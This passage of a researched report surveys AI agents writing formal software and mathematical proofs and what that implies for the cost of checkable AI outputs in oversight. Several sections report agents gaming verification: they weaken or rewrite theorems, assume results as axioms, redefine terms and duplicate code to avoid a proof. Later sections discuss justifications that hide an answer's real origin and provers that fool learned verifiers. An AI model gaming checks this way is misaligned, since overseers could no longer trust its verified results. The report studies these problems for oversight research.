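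The two percentages probably understate the progress. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* that GPT-4 was tested on relatively easy theorems, with proofs of one to five steps. Nearly 40% of them needed only one line. Zhang and colleagues instead tested every theorem in the files that seL4's developers call important.

A fairer comparison comes from He and colleagues. On a benchmark where earlier models had proved 88 of 1,077 seL4 theorems (8%), their system proved up to 77.6%. A small model suggests one proof step at a time and Isabelle runs it. Other programs then look for counterexamples, to avoid wasting time on false goals. If the search fails, an older automatic prover tries to finish the proof. When experts worked with the system, it reduced their proof-writing effort by an average of 71.1%.

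All these tests leave out an important part of the original work, which was working out what to prove. In one example, the model only had to prove that swapping two capabilities preserves a condition called valid_objs, which rules out pointers to objects that no longer exist. Somebody had already worked out that the kernel needed this condition.

### Every lemma in the core of Iris

Iris is a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving a single lemma in it can take an expert hours or days. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system, Aria, that proved all 4,257 lemmas targeted in the core of Iris. Aria uses Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7, and neither was built for proofs.

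For each lemma, Aria works as follows:

1. A control program removes the existing proof, leaves the statement in place and gives the agent the lemma's name.
2. The agent reads the file and writes a proof, often by adapting the proof of a similar lemma.
3. The proof assistant runs the proof step by step. If a step fails or takes more than 300 seconds, the control program sends the agent the line number, the error and the goal that remained at that point.
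4. The agent revises its proof, with its earlier attempts still in view. It can retry up to 30 times.
5. The control program accepts the proof if the proof assistant does and the original lemma is still there, unaltered.

Suppose the agent has to derive "Q and P" from "P and Q", and mistakenly uses P where it needs Q. The control program identifies that line and reports that Q still needs a proof, which is much more useful than reporting only that the proof failed.

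The researchers ran Aria on three other collections as well, and it proved every lemma in them.

| Collection | Lemmas | Proved at first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Safety of Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| Theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| New Lean version of parts of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The core of Iris took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. The quickest lemma took 9 seconds and the slowest 4.7 hours. We can't calculate a ratio of machine time to human time from these figures, because nobody recorded how long the original proofs took and the people writing them were designing the logic at the same time.

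Aria might have remembered some of the proofs, since Iris has been public since 2015 and its proofs could well have been in the model's training data. The researchers cut off the agent's network access and hid the project's version history, which stopped it from looking the proofs up but not from recalling them. They report that the agent's proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial. This is weak evidence against recall, because a model could remember an argument and write it out differently.

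The 72 Lean lemmas are a better test, since no Lean proofs of them existed. But the same parts of Iris have published proofs in Rocq, and the agent may have recalled ideas from those proofs and translated them. Recall may explain some of Aria's speed, though it is unlikely to explain most of its success, because later agents also proved large numbers of newly written theorems.

Aria also received the statements and the surrounding definitions, whereas the people who built Iris had to discover which 4,257 statements were true, useful, and small enough to prove one at a time. The Lean version divides its material more finely than the original, into 72 lemmas instead of 49. Aria needed 97 seconds per Lean lemma, compared with 149 seconds per original lemma. The total was about two hours either way, so the finer division made the proofs more reliable without saving much time.

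Unmodified agents now do well on other existing code too. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 100 proof tasks from 11 software repositories. With no special proof tools, they solved 93 to 100 tasks for a total of $68 to $157, depending on the model and settings. Only 82 to 89 of the proofs in each run met a stricter standard that allows only Lean's three usual axioms. Some of the others relied on repository lemmas that nobody had fully proved.

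### The gap between code and proof

Models used to be far better at writing code than at proving it correct. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programming problems in Lean, but valid proofs for only 4.9%.

Later scores are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in how much the model must write. *P³* (2026) separates benchmarks where the model writes the specification, code and proof from those that supply the specification, or both the specification and the code. Scores also vary by language. In the vericoding benchmark of September 2025, which supplies the specification, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean needs more explicit steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning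 and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model reached about 89% in a related test where models only had to add hints to finished Dafny code.

The vericoding tasks differed from language to language, and many were easy. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash produced acceptable verified programs for 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. These scores are lower than the vericoding scores because the algorithms are harder.

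In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on writing specifications, code and proofs for about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and adequate specifications for 57.16%. When given the specification and code, it proved the code correct for 13.82% of the problems. It completed all three stages for only 6.76%.

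By October 2026, agents had nearly closed the gap between code and proof on all three benchmarks. The new VERINA and AlgoVeri scores below come from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), and the new VeriContest score comes from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

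| Benchmark | Earlier score | October 2026 | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 4.9% | 100% | Repeated attempts, up to $30 per problem |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | 7.8% | 93.5% | Code supplied, up to $30 per problem |
| VeriContest | 13.8% | 100% | Proofs in Lean instead of Verus, with up to 40 official checks |

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the system resolved every VERINA and AlgoVeri task. The paper counts a task as resolved even if the system proves the statement false, so the result doesn't mean every program was correct.

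Better models and repeated attempts both contributed to the rise. Serbanuta and colleagues returned to VeriContest's original Verus format and gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 of them (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Its first-attempt score was already well above GPT-5.5's 13.8% on the whole benchmark, though Opus 5.5 may have seen the published proofs in training.

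A smaller test varied only the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, made 43 attempts at ten theorems and proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest reasoning effort and all ten at every higher setting. At medium effort, the proofs cost about 50 cents per theorem.

Progress on producing a specification, code and proof together is less clear. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 7.79% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems using Opus 4.7, which had scored 1.88% there with a single attempt and no supporting system. Newer models would probably do better, since they have almost no difficulty with the proof stage.

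### What a one-dollar proof contains

Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies software for customers. Their system restates a program's specification in a form it can process and translates both the specification and the Rust code into Lean. The specification becomes one or more theorems for an agent to prove.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps the digits it has still to process in one variable and the answer so far in another. For 123, the two variables change like this:

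| Digits left | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The agent needed an invariant, a condition that holds in every row. It chose the condition that reversing the remaining digits and appending them to the answer so far gives the final answer. In the second row, reversing 12 gives 21, and putting 21 after the 3 gives 321. If one pass through the loop preserves this condition, the answer must be right when no digits remain. Opus 5.5 found the invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes, adding about 150 lines of Lean.

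The complete benchmark produced 1,325 theorems. Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, with three agents working at once, for $1,792. Half the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67. A second run used a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, on each theorem first and Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed, which reduced the recorded cost to $643, or 48 cents per proof.

These prices don't include the specifications, which experts had already written and reviewed. The result also depends on an accurate translation from Rust to Lean. The researchers ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no difference from the originals, but tests can't cover every input. They say they don't yet know how well their results will apply to customers' software, where people have to write the specifications from scratch.

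### Larger programs

Ganguly and colleagues created a harder test by having a model write statements about 2,045 programs, most of which needed loops, bounded numbers and arrays. Given 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The rate was 84.1% for statements about unusual inputs and 31.0% for the fullest descriptions of what a program should do.

This result looks worse than the perfect score on VeriContest, although both tests use competitive-programming problems translated from Rust by the same kind of tool. One likely reason is that every VeriContest specification came with a proof, while nobody had shown that all of the newer statements were true. The researchers removed some false statements with automatic tests, but others may have remained in the sample and lowered the score.

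Language models struggle more clearly with whole repositories. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 real software projects to Lean and supplied 2,705 specifications for them. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, using GPT-5.5, wrote the code and proved every specification in 27 projects. When given the code, it proved every specification in 25. For ten projects, no agent succeeded in either version of the test.

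The best agent met 87.3% of the individual specifications when it wrote the code itself. Its failures were concentrated in a few projects, where groups of specifications depended on the same missing invariants. A project has an average of 63 specifications, so if the failures had been spread evenly, the agent would have completed almost no projects. Agents usually settled on their code early, spent the remaining time on proofs, and rarely changed the code when a proof got stuck.

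Yao and colleagues improved results on the same projects with a system that records how lemmas depend on one another, so that a lemma can be reused in several proofs, and decides how much computation to spend on each goal. With the code supplied, it completed up to 26 of the 43 projects, while ordinary coding agents using the same models completed at most three. However, the GPT-5.5 agent had already completed 25 in the earlier test, so much of the advantage may disappear with a stronger model or more reasoning effort.

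### Choosing code that is easier to prove

An agent that writes both the code and the proof can choose an algorithm that is easier to verify. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the simpler versions, compared with 201 for the original code. This is a performance tax, because the agents gave up speed to make their code easier to verify.

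Zhao and colleagues saw the same behaviour in AlgoVeri. One task is to implement union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group. The standard version shortens its internal paths during each search to make later searches faster, but some models left out this step. The proof checker accepted the slower version because the specification covered only the answers. A second model then compared each program with the requested algorithm. Rejecting the programs that failed this comparison, along with those that cheated outright, reduced Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%.

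Slow code was even more common in *AxDafny* (2026), which describes an agent that writes verified Dafny programs for competition problems. The researchers translated the programs into Python and ran them on the original tests.

| Difficulty | Verified programs | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 of 100 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 of 100 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

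None of the verified programs gave a wrong answer, but more than half of the programs for easy problems and nearly all of those for medium problems were too inefficient to use in the competition. Translation into Python, a slow language, must account for some of this inefficiency. To measure the performance tax, one would also need to know how many of the problems the same model could solve within the competition's limits without having to supply a proof.

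### Specifications as the new bottleneck

An agent can run a proof checker on each attempt and keep trying until a proof passes, but no checker can verify that the specification matches what the user wanted. As proofs become easier to produce, writing and reviewing specifications therefore takes up a larger share of the remaining work.

Specifications that leave out a condition, as in the sorting example, can pass expert review. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number is absent. The original specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues found the error by testing specifications against answers they knew to be wrong, which exposed 60 incomplete specifications in the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues cite a company's finding that 10% of VERINA's specifications contained errors.

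A program can also count as verified when little about it has been proved. Vempaty and colleagues repeated an earlier method for generating verified code with Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on a standard set of programming tasks. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any statement of what the result had to satisfy, and in 1.9% that statement referred to the separate specification. For the rest, Dafny mostly checked basic properties, such as whether the program was well formed and would finish. The method's instructions didn't require more, so the problem is how people report the score.

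Their own system requires every proof to refer to the program's specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The most obvious explanation is that the model wrote specifications that didn't capture the task, though some failures may have other causes.

Agents also change specifications to get a proof accepted. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents weaken or rewrite theorems, or assume the result as an axiom. On the specifications that the best agent in Vero failed to meet, the grader rejected 14% of its attempts as cheating.

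Some changes are hard to spot because the theorem's wording stays the same. Lwin gives the example of a theorem stating that some number is the greatest in a set. This normally means that the number belongs to the set and that nothing in the set is larger. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only that the number belongs to the set, any member of the set will satisfy the theorem.

Defences work well when a person has fixed the specification in advance. Serbanuta and colleagues reject a proof if the agent changes even one character of the theorem or the code around it, or uses an axiom outside Lean's usual three. Lwin adds a second agent that reviews the proof without seeing how the first one produced it. These checks help much less when an agent also writes the specification, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

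### One programmer's experience

Benchmarks usually leave out the time people spend writing specifications and supervising agents. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Arnaud Spiwack (2026), a programmer with a doctorate in formal proof, tried to measure the whole process informally by building a small SAT solver. Spiwack reports writing almost nothing but the specifications and leaving the agent to produce the code and proofs in Rocq.

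The work went considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but Spiwack thinks that writing the program without a proof would have been faster still. The solver's main specification was simple, but proving it required an invariant about 50 lines long. Spiwack forgot parts of the invariant, and the agent spent a long time trying to prove something false before they corrected the invariant together.

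The agent also needed close supervision. It altered specifications, assumed lemmas it should have proved and wrote slow code. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Spiwack had to read the code carefully despite the proofs, and suggests keeping the most important statements separately so that changes to them stand out.

Spiwack guesses that the proofs used about a hundred times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as the code. The work often used up a week's allowance in under two days. The finished proof was more than 7,000 lines long, and Spiwack no longer understood it. That made it hard to improve a badly organized proof or tell whether the agent was making progress. People may still need to understand such proofs to limit the effort that later work takes.

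Agents were more clearly useful for keeping proofs up to date. When Spiwack changed the program, the agent found the affected proofs and repaired them, adding lemmas in other files where needed. This could reduce one of the largest continuing burdens of verified software. Spiwack also cites a report by Nik Swamy, who works on the proof-oriented language F*, about using agents to move a verified garbage collector to a new version of the language. The project still took a lot of human work, but considerably less than a manual conversion would have.

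Spiwack's account covers one small project, and Spiwack's employer sells programming services. The account's main conclusion is still plausible, because someone has to decide what to prove even when proofs are easy to produce.

The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much the total could fall. Excluding the reusable tools, the verified kernel took about six times as much work as the code alone. If agents had done all the proof work, people would have done only 1.2 times as much work as the code alone took. If people still had to find and prove the invariants, the multiple would be 4.1. Agents can already find the invariant for a short loop, but in Vero they often missed the ones that large parts of a project share, so 1.2 is too optimistic for a new kernel for now.

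## Can a model solve first and make the answer checkable afterwards?

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the accuracy loss they had measured by having one model concentrate on getting answers right and a second rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. Kim and Lee built such a system and lost almost no accuracy, largely because they told the second model to repeat the first one's answer. They don't report how many correct answers the verifier could confirm. AI developers have since produced versions of very long mathematical arguments that Lean can check, but these proofs can be almost impossible for people to read.

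### A solver and two translators

Kim and Lee first train a solver and reward it only for right answers. They then keep the solver fixed and train a translator, which receives the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution. The translator plays one of two roles:

- **The faithful translator** has to argue convincingly for the solver's answer, whether or not it is right.
- **The sneaky translator** has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. It sees the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know what to avoid.

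The verifier reads the problem and the translation, but not the solver's own text, and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

Kim and Lee prove that the players are at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold. The faithful translator keeps the answer because changing it would always lower its reward. The rest of the proof resembles the one for the original game, except that it also covers problems the solver gets wrong. On those problems, both translators argue for wrong answers, and a sound verifier scores both zero.

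The theorem therefore allows a solver that gets nearly half its problems wrong to be part of an equilibrium. Like the original theorem, it assumes that an error-free verifier is available.

### How the reward treats wrong answers

During training, the translator writes four translations of each solution. The training program measures how many standard deviations each verifier score is above or below the group's average. A translation gets a reward of −2 if it doesn't fit its role or if its score is no better than average. Otherwise, the reward is the score itself, except that the training program reverses the sign for a faithful translation of a wrong answer.

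The following invented group has four faithful translations, all of which keep the solver's answer:

| Verifier's score compared with average | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| +0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The reversal discourages the translator from making a wrong answer look very convincing, but the highest reward in the last column still goes to a translation slightly more convincing than average. The two least convincing translations get the lowest rewards. This is true of any group of four, because no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the reversed reward never falls as low as −2.

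A faithful translation that corrects the solver's mistake also gets −2. The translator therefore learns to justify the answer it receives, and it has no way to report that the answer looks wrong.

### What the experiment found

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the faithful translator got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The prover that Kim and Lee trained jointly for accuracy and checkability, as in the original experiment, got 22.3% right. If the translations were at least as checkable as that prover's solutions, separating solving from translating would have reduced the legibility tax from about 35 percentage points to almost nothing.

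The evidence that the translations are checkable is limited. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the eight rounds, but they did not test whether people could judge them.

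In the published example, the faithful translator's solution became shorter but not easier to check. The problem asks for the total number of books borrowed over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. Before training, the faithful translator took five wordy steps and finished by adding 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, it gave 42 for the first day, worked out 126 for the second, and stated the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final solution had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. To tell which solution is right, a reader has to notice the missing addition and do it. The verifier may have learned to do this addition itself, which would have left the faithful translator no reason to write it out.

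The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and the problems all came from one collection of grade-school math. When Kim and Lee tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, they saw little improvement in legibility. It is hard to know whether the method would work on problems where the verifier can't easily fill in a missing step.

The joint prover was also at a disadvantage because, like the prover in the original experiment, it spent half its training in the sneaky role and had no separate place to work out the answer. A better comparison would give it a private scratchpad and as much total training as the two-model system.

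### Where the cost goes

Preserving the answer is easy in this design because the faithful translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell the translator to end with it. A program that only copied the answer would have scored 57.0%. The 56.9% figure is therefore evidence that training didn't break the copying, but it is very weak evidence of how hard it is to justify right answers.

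Translating a solution into a checkable form still takes extra computation. If the translation is as long as the original solution, the system writes twice as much text, which is a tax of about 100% by Leike's measure. The tax would be much lower for a model that reasons at length. If the solver writes 10,000 words and the translation takes 500, the system writes 5% more, though the translator also has to read the solution. Developers could reduce the tax further by translating only the answers that somebody wants to check. They would still have to train a translator and a verifier over several rounds, which is a development tax.

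Some right answers will also remain unconfirmed. If the verifier accepted 80% of the translations that end in a right answer, someone who relied only on accepted answers would get right answers to about 46% of the problems instead of 57%, which is still much better than the joint prover's 22.3%. The two-model system would provide more confirmed right answers than the joint prover if the verifier accepted at least 40% of the two-model system's right answers, even if it accepted all of the joint prover's. Kim and Lee don't give an acceptance rate for either system.

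Translation is likely to be harder when the solver reaches a right answer without a usable argument. If a model correctly guesses that a logical formula has no solution, the translator has to find the proof itself, which could take at least as much ability as solving the problem.

The solver's own text may also become less readable, because nothing in its training rewards clarity. Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model only for correctness. If developers rely on a monitor that reads the solver's reasoning, adding a translator could therefore make that monitor less effective.

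### Justifying an answer without revealing its origin

A translation can support the solver's answer with an argument the solver never used. Kim and Lee instruct the faithful translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. A check like translation validation, which compares a compiler's output with its source, would need the solver's text, but their verifier doesn't receive it.

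Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how far the two arguments can differ. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a written proof into Lean. The statement to prove was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

The written proof incorrectly factors the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but this factorization equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, so the statement is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

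The same thing can happen less visibly in research. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found steps where the paper and the Lean proof differ. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and is proved by a substantially different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that Lean has confirmed the final theorem and not every step in the paper, so the paper still needs ordinary review.

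They also argue that no general method can translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often a good model mistranslates an ordinary proof. The examples are better evidence of a practical problem.

Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A justification is enough if the answer can be given a clear pass-or-fail test, as with a theorem or the age of Shawna's father.

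Where an answer came from matters more when several answers would pass the test. Suppose a company asks a model to choose a supplier that meets its limits on price and delivery time, and five suppliers qualify. A translator can prove that the chosen supplier qualifies, but someone reading the proof won't learn that the solver preferred it because of a sentence on the supplier's website addressed to AI systems. Similarly, many programs can satisfy one specification, and a proof that a program returns the right output may not rule out that it also sends data to someone else.

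An overseer may also want to know how the model will behave on tasks that nobody checks. If a model found its answers in a leaked answer key, correct justifications written afterwards would hide that it may be unable to solve similar problems without the key. To find this out, people still have to examine the solver's own reasoning or behaviour, and translating the answer into a checkable form doesn't reduce that work.

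### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem provides a much larger test of making a finished argument checkable. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a version that Lean could check, following a simplified account of Wiles's argument from the same period.

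The work took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics or Lean during the run. The agents did build on existing Lean libraries and adapted 106 files from two of them.

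The translation was hard even with a complete solution. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. That run produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these would have cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, though Anthropic used its own internal model and would have paid less.

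Wiles's proof is 129 pages long, so the Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each page. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). The ratio is misleading here because Wiles could cite earlier results that Lean's main library, Mathlib, did not contain. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalize the theorem, estimates that the agents had to work through thousands of pages of literature.

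Formalizing a long argument has nonetheless become much faster. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 132,800 hours of work to formalize. OpenAI's Lean verification took 17 hours. Cook describes this as a cost reduction of four orders of magnitude, but the 17 hours are elapsed time and the 132,800 are hours of labour, so the comparison is better evidence of a lower time-to-deployment tax than of a lower development tax.

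The check added little confidence in the theorem itself, because Buzzard already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%. Formalization is more useful for new arguments, which can contain serious errors that take experts months to find. For example, Wiles presented his proof in 1993, and two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to fix.

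### The Riemann proof became 220 times shorter

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no readable original. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released it only in Lean and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify the proof within a day because they didn't have to understand the argument. They needed to know that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Only the first required people to read any mathematics, and experts had already reviewed the statement because it was part of Mathlib. Programs checked the other three, and one independent checker went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean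 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same five theorems, with identical statements. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof, not from Lean's requirements. The 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem may be just as far from the minimum, so the length of a first machine-written proof is a poor estimate of how much work it takes to make a proof checkable.

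Sernau and colleagues also released an edition meant to be more readable. At about 300,000 lines, it is roughly four times as long as the compact edition but still far shorter than the original. Cutting unnecessary material helps both a proof checker and a human reader, but past some point the reader needs explanations and intermediate steps that the checker does not.

### Making a checked proof readable

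Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three recent AI-assisted proofs by how well people have digested them. All three have Lean versions. The first, about a simplified model of fluid flow, also has a human-readable paper. The second is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Its paper has a clear general strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last. Lean's acceptance is equally good evidence for all three theorems, but it can't measure how well people understand the proofs.

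Moving up this ranking takes work. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked extensively for several weeks to put an earlier set of AI-assisted arguments into an acceptable form. Those arguments also had Lean proofs.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the work has only begun. Rubinstein's unfinished guide, which several AI models helped to write, grew by about 100 pages in a day. Another reading project, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. It finds that the main difficulty is one estimate about prime numbers, from which fairly standard methods lead to the hypothesis. Mathematicians can use this outline to decide where to look, but they still need the Lean code to check the difficult estimate.

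The need for human review also limits how easily a proof can be reused. None of the Fermat proof can enter Mathlib as it stands. Buzzard, who helps maintain the library, says that Mathlib doesn't accept AI reviews and that human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-generated code. More than 600 other contributions were already waiting for review. Even if reviewers were willing to read the Fermat code, other projects would find it awkward to build on because it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

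A user who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can read the statement and leave the proof to the checker. Someone who wants to apply the proof's ideas to another problem needs an explanation, and researchers may now have less reason to write one. According to Computational Complexity, researchers have begun using Lean proofs as time-stamps to establish who proved a result before anyone writes an explainable version. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that mathematicians traditionally receive for new proofs.

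## Do the software figures predict the cost of training AI for oversight?

Figures from verified software predict the cost of checkable AI outputs well only when those outputs are programs or theorems. For other tasks with an exact test of correctness, they suggest a performance tax of very roughly 10% to 100%. They are little help in predicting the tax on open-ended tasks or how much training a learned verifier needs. The acceptable size of the tax depends on the use. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that even 10% may be too much for a commercial product, while 10 or even 100 times the cost might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

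### Tasks without a specification

Every proof of a program starts from a written specification. Prover-verifier training doesn't need one if the problems have known answers, because the answer key determines which solutions are correct. In this respect, the training takes less work than software proof. Kirchner and colleagues used only problems with known answers, which they describe as the easier case.

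Many tasks have neither a specification nor an answer key. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could train the model to minimize something easier to measure, such as complaints, but a capable model may then learn to give advice that draws few complaints and still does harm.

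For such tasks, the developer must pay for human judgement throughout training, which none of the software figures include. The legibility tax is also hard to define, because it compares a checkable model with one trained only to be right. This difference pushes the estimate up, and for the most open-ended tasks there may be no meaningful figure.

### One proof or many checks

Amazon's verified authorization engine took four years to build and makes a billion decisions a second, so the proof adds almost no work per decision. Each new answer from a language model needs its own check. At 45 seconds each, the time limit in OpenAI's human study, every million answers would take 12,500 hours to check. That is about seven person-years, compared with 11 for seL4's kernel proof.

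Developers can reduce this work by checking only a sample or by using a small model as the verifier. They also need to do the training only once per model, much as the seL4 team did its proof once. But Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same class of model as the helpful one. A more capable prover could find weaknesses in the old verifier that training did not expose, so developers would probably have to repeat at least some of the training for each new model. The software figures are therefore probably too low for AI systems that answer many questions or change often.

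### Verifiers that make mistakes

A proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem, so the software figures include the work of proving the last and hardest invariants. A learned verifier can be useful even if it makes mistakes, so developers can stop training it once reducing its errors further isn't worth the effort. This lowers the estimate for training AI for oversight.

The usefulness of an imperfect verifier depends on the prover. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a prover on easy and hard tasks.

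| Tasks | Prover's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 720 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Hard | 20% | 180 | 40 | 81.8% |

The same verifier lets through four times as many wrong answers on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, even if it judges both equally well, and in practice it would probably judge the hard ones less well. Tolerating errors therefore saves the most on easy tasks, where people need a verifier least.

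### Labour and computation

The cost of verifying seL4 was mostly expert labour. Prover-verifier training mostly uses computation, and there is no stable rate for converting labour into computation. For about a dollar, coding agents now write some proofs that would once have taken an expert hours, so any conversion based on seL4's person-years would already be out of date.

Labour also grows differently in the two cases. The effort of proving software correct seems to grow faster than the software, whereas Leike thought that most of the cost of aligning GPT-3 didn't depend on the model's size. If a model costs 100 units to develop and 10 to align, the development tax is 10%, but if development costs 1,000 and alignment still costs 10, the tax is 1%.

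This makes seL4's labour figures look too high as a forecast for large AI models. However, prover-verifier training puts the prover itself through several rounds of reinforcement learning, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the model. Leike also expected existing alignment methods to stop working once models took on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then have to pay for new methods as well as repeating the old ones.

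### Provers that look for weaknesses

A proof assistant applies the same rules however capable the prover is. David Dalrymple made this point in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he ran a research programme. Cheating is much harder with a proof than with tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a model can pass tests by handling only the cases tested. A stronger prover therefore makes formal proofs easier to produce, and it threatens soundness only through bugs in the checker or gaps in the specification.

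When the verifier is a learned model, a stronger prover is also better at fooling it. Kirchner and colleagues compare their method to training image classifiers to resist images altered to mislead them, a field in which a decade of work had only limited success.

This is probably the most important difference, and it raises the estimate by more as models improve. The size of the effect is unknown, and we can't estimate it from the software record, because Isabelle doesn't need retraining when a better mathematician starts using it.

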